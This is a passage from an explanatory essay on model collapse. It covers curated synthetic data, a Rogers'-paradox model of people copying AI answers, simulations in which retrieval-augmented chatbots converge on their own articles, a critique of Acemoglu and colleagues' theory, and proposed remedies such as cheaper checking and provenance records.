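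The last row shows a risk of training on curated synthetic data, meaning model output that developers select before training on it. Selecting the most plausible sentences was worse than not selecting at all, because rare words make a sentence look less plausible. OPT-125m behaved similarly. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained when the more likely half of the output was kept each time, compared with 57% when a random half was kept.

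Selection can help if it brings in information from outside the model. The same paper reviews work from 2024 to 2026 in which checking answers against the truth prevented collapse, although a checker can improve a model only up to the checker's own level. Lean can check mathematics, but no similar tool exists for an essay on the causes of a war.

### Where new human text comes from

Old human text doesn't include what has changed since it was written. To study this, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* used 2,000 invented people who sometimes moved to another city. In each generation, 30% of the training text stated where people currently lived, and the previous model wrote the rest. When 40% of the people moved between generations, models trained on this mix gave an outdated city for 21% of them, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on current text.

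Someone therefore has to keep finding out what is true, and AI weakens the incentive to do so. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself costs c. You are then always right, and you gain 1 − c. Asking a model is free and gains you a, the model's accuracy. If a is higher than 1 − c, more people ask and then write down what the model told them. The next model learns from their writing, receives less new information and becomes less accurate. This continues until

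a = 1 − c.

If c is 0.3, the model ends up right 70% of the time, and people gain 0.7 on average, the same as before the model existed. This is a version of Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result in which copying spreads because it takes little effort, but it leaves the population no better off.

The paradox weakens when learning takes more effort for some people than for others. With that effort spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average gain is 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and the people who find learning hardest benefit most.

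Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, predict a worse outcome. In their economic model, AI benefits individuals at first but then leaves society worse off for the most important types of tasks. The amount of harm depends on the severity of model collapse and the strength of people's incentive to do the task without AI. Neither theory's account of how people respond has been tested on real users.

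### Models that retrieve their own answers

A chatbot that searches the web can start repeating itself without any new training. Druck and Smith simulated this in August 2026 in *RAG Collapse*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. The simulation used 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, and started from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited.

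In Druck and Smith's most realistic design, a model answered the question ten times from the pages a search returned. It then expanded one answer into an online article, which was added to the searchable pages so that the next round's answers could draw on it. The simulation ran for up to 30 rounds. For questions that compare named things, they counted a collapse when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For other questions, they counted a collapse when every pair of answers they sampled had essentially the same meaning.

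Across all designs, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Answers that were already uniform at the start explain only a small part of this result. In the largest test, with 742 comparison questions, the share of uniform answers rose from 7% to 74%. There was no collapse when the model added no articles.

The surviving answers weren't always the most popular ones. The game Half-Life appeared in all ten initial answers about the best video games and in none of the final ones. When Druck and Smith ran the streamer question nine times, different names survived each time.

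A single article was often enough to start the process, because the models were much more likely to cite their own articles than other pages. In the second round of one design, they cited 39% of the articles they had written, 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written pages. This was partly because their articles answered the question directly. Among pages that a model rated equally highly for directness, relevance and organization, the gap narrowed to 38% against 13%.

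The simulations leave out almost everything else that happens on the web. People and other models published nothing new during the 30 rounds, and nobody corrected or disputed an article. Druck and Smith don't claim that such a collapse is already happening. But the conditions for it exist, since their detector classified 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-written or mixed, compared with roughly 10% on the web as a whole. The difference is probably because lists of the best products contain so much AI text.

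Search engines could try to filter out AI-written pages, but some AI answers would still get through in pages written by people. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the ten best films ever made and then write the article unaided. Because every word is the journalist's, the article would have no watermark, and a detector that examines wording would correctly label it as human. But the list would still be ChatGPT's, and if ChatGPT later retrieved the article, its earlier answer would appear to have been confirmed by a person.

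How strongly such articles would influence a model is unknown because Druck and Smith didn't simulate them. Journalists who all read the same top search results could cause a similar narrowing. The problem also affects the standard remedy for model collapse, which is to add human-written text to the training data, because developers can't assume that this text contains human knowledge.

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

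In July 2026, Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, published a detailed critique of the argument by Acemoglu and colleagues. They accept that AI can reduce what people contribute to shared knowledge but doubt that collapse will follow. They raise five objections:

- The theory divides knowledge into two fixed types and ignores new skills that AI may create.
- It assumes that AI produces no general knowledge.
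- Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the collapse depends.
- People have wrongly predicted intellectual decline since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory.
- No company would deliberately make its AI less accurate.

The most damaging objection is that there is no estimate of the elasticity ε. Experiments show that people who get answers from AI often do less of the work themselves, but they don't show whether ε is above or below 4. The elasticity probably differs between occupations. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors and lawyers to keep studying because of licensing, liability and reputation, whereas someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work has no such reason.

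Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how much people contribute to public knowledge as companies introduce AI assistants at different times. This would be useful but, as they acknowledge, it wouldn't measure the parameter the theory needs. They define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, while the theory's threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. Someone could react strongly to rewards and still hardly react to better AI, if the AI barely changed the reward for that person's effort.

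There is better evidence that people share less in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. But the discussions may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Programmers may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems and publish the solutions. A fall in questions on one site is therefore not enough to show that knowledge was lost.

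Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, which they call the theory's most distinctive prediction. This is a good test of model collapse. But in the equations by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy τ is fixed regardless of public knowledge, and people become unable to use advice that is still good. Finding that AI advice hadn't become worse would therefore not refute Acemoglu and colleagues' theory.

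The success of writing and printing is a weaker objection than it looks, because societies have also lost knowledge. Peterson's examples include the Roman recipe for concrete and the many languages that no longer have speakers or records. None of these examples shows how often a new technology for storing or finding information causes such losses.

### Does AI that makes discoveries prevent a collapse?

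The objection about AI's own contributions has become stronger since July, because AI has proved several famous conjectures. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly answered it, though, in an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount of new public knowledge, s, each period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ₂ × I × e + s) + Σ².

Public knowledge can then never fall to zero, and its level depends heavily on s. Suppose people make no effort and Σ² is 1, so that X can't exceed 1. Public knowledge then settles at about 0.62 if s is 1 and about 0.92 if s is 10. In these equations, an AI that discovers enough can therefore replace nearly all the lost human effort.

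In the extension, more accurate advice still reduces public knowledge, but s stays constant as accuracy rises. The same advances in AI may improve both. If discoveries grow fast enough, better AI could increase public knowledge overall, a case the extension doesn't cover.

The equations treat public knowledge as something everyone has without effort, but even experts had to work to understand the AI's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. If nobody does that work, AI adds to the written record while the number of people who can use the record may fall.

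Discoveries made with AI are also concentrated in fields where results are easy to check. A model that can prove a theorem may still give most people the same few suggestions about poverty. The narrowing Peterson describes could therefore continue in politics, history and the arts even while AI rapidly expands mathematics.

### Proposed remedies

#### Less precise advice

In Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model, if AI is accurate enough to reduce welfare, adding random errors to its advice can raise welfare. When public knowledge is already low and ε is above 4, the best policy is to withhold the advice completely until people have rebuilt their knowledge, then allow it up to a fixed level of accuracy.

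This would be very hard to do safely. In a very large community, the ideal accuracy is 1/α of the level that causes collapse. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so exceeding the ideal by 25% would be enough to cause it, and nobody knows α. The errors would also harm people immediately, such as a patient who gets worse advice about her kidneys so that future doctors will study harder.

Kallel and El Louadi add that companies would lose customers by making their products worse, and that a general limit would need international agreement. Rules for a single profession are more realistic. A gentler way to preserve effort is to withhold finished answers instead of corrupting them. The mathematics tutor that withheld solutions from students avoided the harm to their exam results without giving them false information.

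#### Better pooling of human knowledge

Both papers support using open repositories, professional bodies and universities to help people share what they learn. In the equations, a larger I always raises public knowledge and welfare and makes collapse less likely. Countries and professions can also do this alone, without an agreement to restrain AI.

However, the benefit grows slowly. The AI accuracy a large community can tolerate rises with the logarithm of its size, so a community of a million can tolerate only about twice as much as one of a thousand. Pooling also requires people to have something to contribute, and a better archive won't help much if programmers no longer post their problems. Kallel and El Louadi therefore suggest rewarding contributors, for example with a better reputation or free access to AI.

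#### Cheaper checking

In the theory that leads to a = 1 − c, people can escape the paradox by checking the model's answers and working out the right answer themselves when the model is wrong. This works if the effort of checking is less than c × (1 − c), which is 0.21 when c is 0.3. If the effort is 0.05, the average gain rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and what people write is correct, so the next model has better text to learn from.

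People clicked a source cited in Google's AI summaries on only about 1% of visits, although such links are meant to make checking easy. Checking through a link still takes effort, because the reader must click it, find the relevant passage and judge it. An answer that displayed the exact sentence from the trial report beside each claim would save more of that effort than a link does.

#### Provenance records

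Provenance records, which are attached to a text and describe where it came from, could help developers keep human writing in their training data and help search engines avoid filling their results with a chatbot's own articles. A filter would have to miss very little, because in one of Druck and Smith's designs, replacing a single page with the model's own article raised the share of uniform answers from 3% to 23% in one round.

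Most existing marks, such as watermarks, record who produced the wording. Filtering by them would remove a Korean scientist's own findings if Claude had translated the paper, but keep the journalist's list of films. Recording whether each claim originated in a trial, an archive, an interview or a chatbot would be more useful for shared knowledge. Software can't reliably recover that from the finished text, so the record would depend on writers tracking their sources and reporting them honestly.
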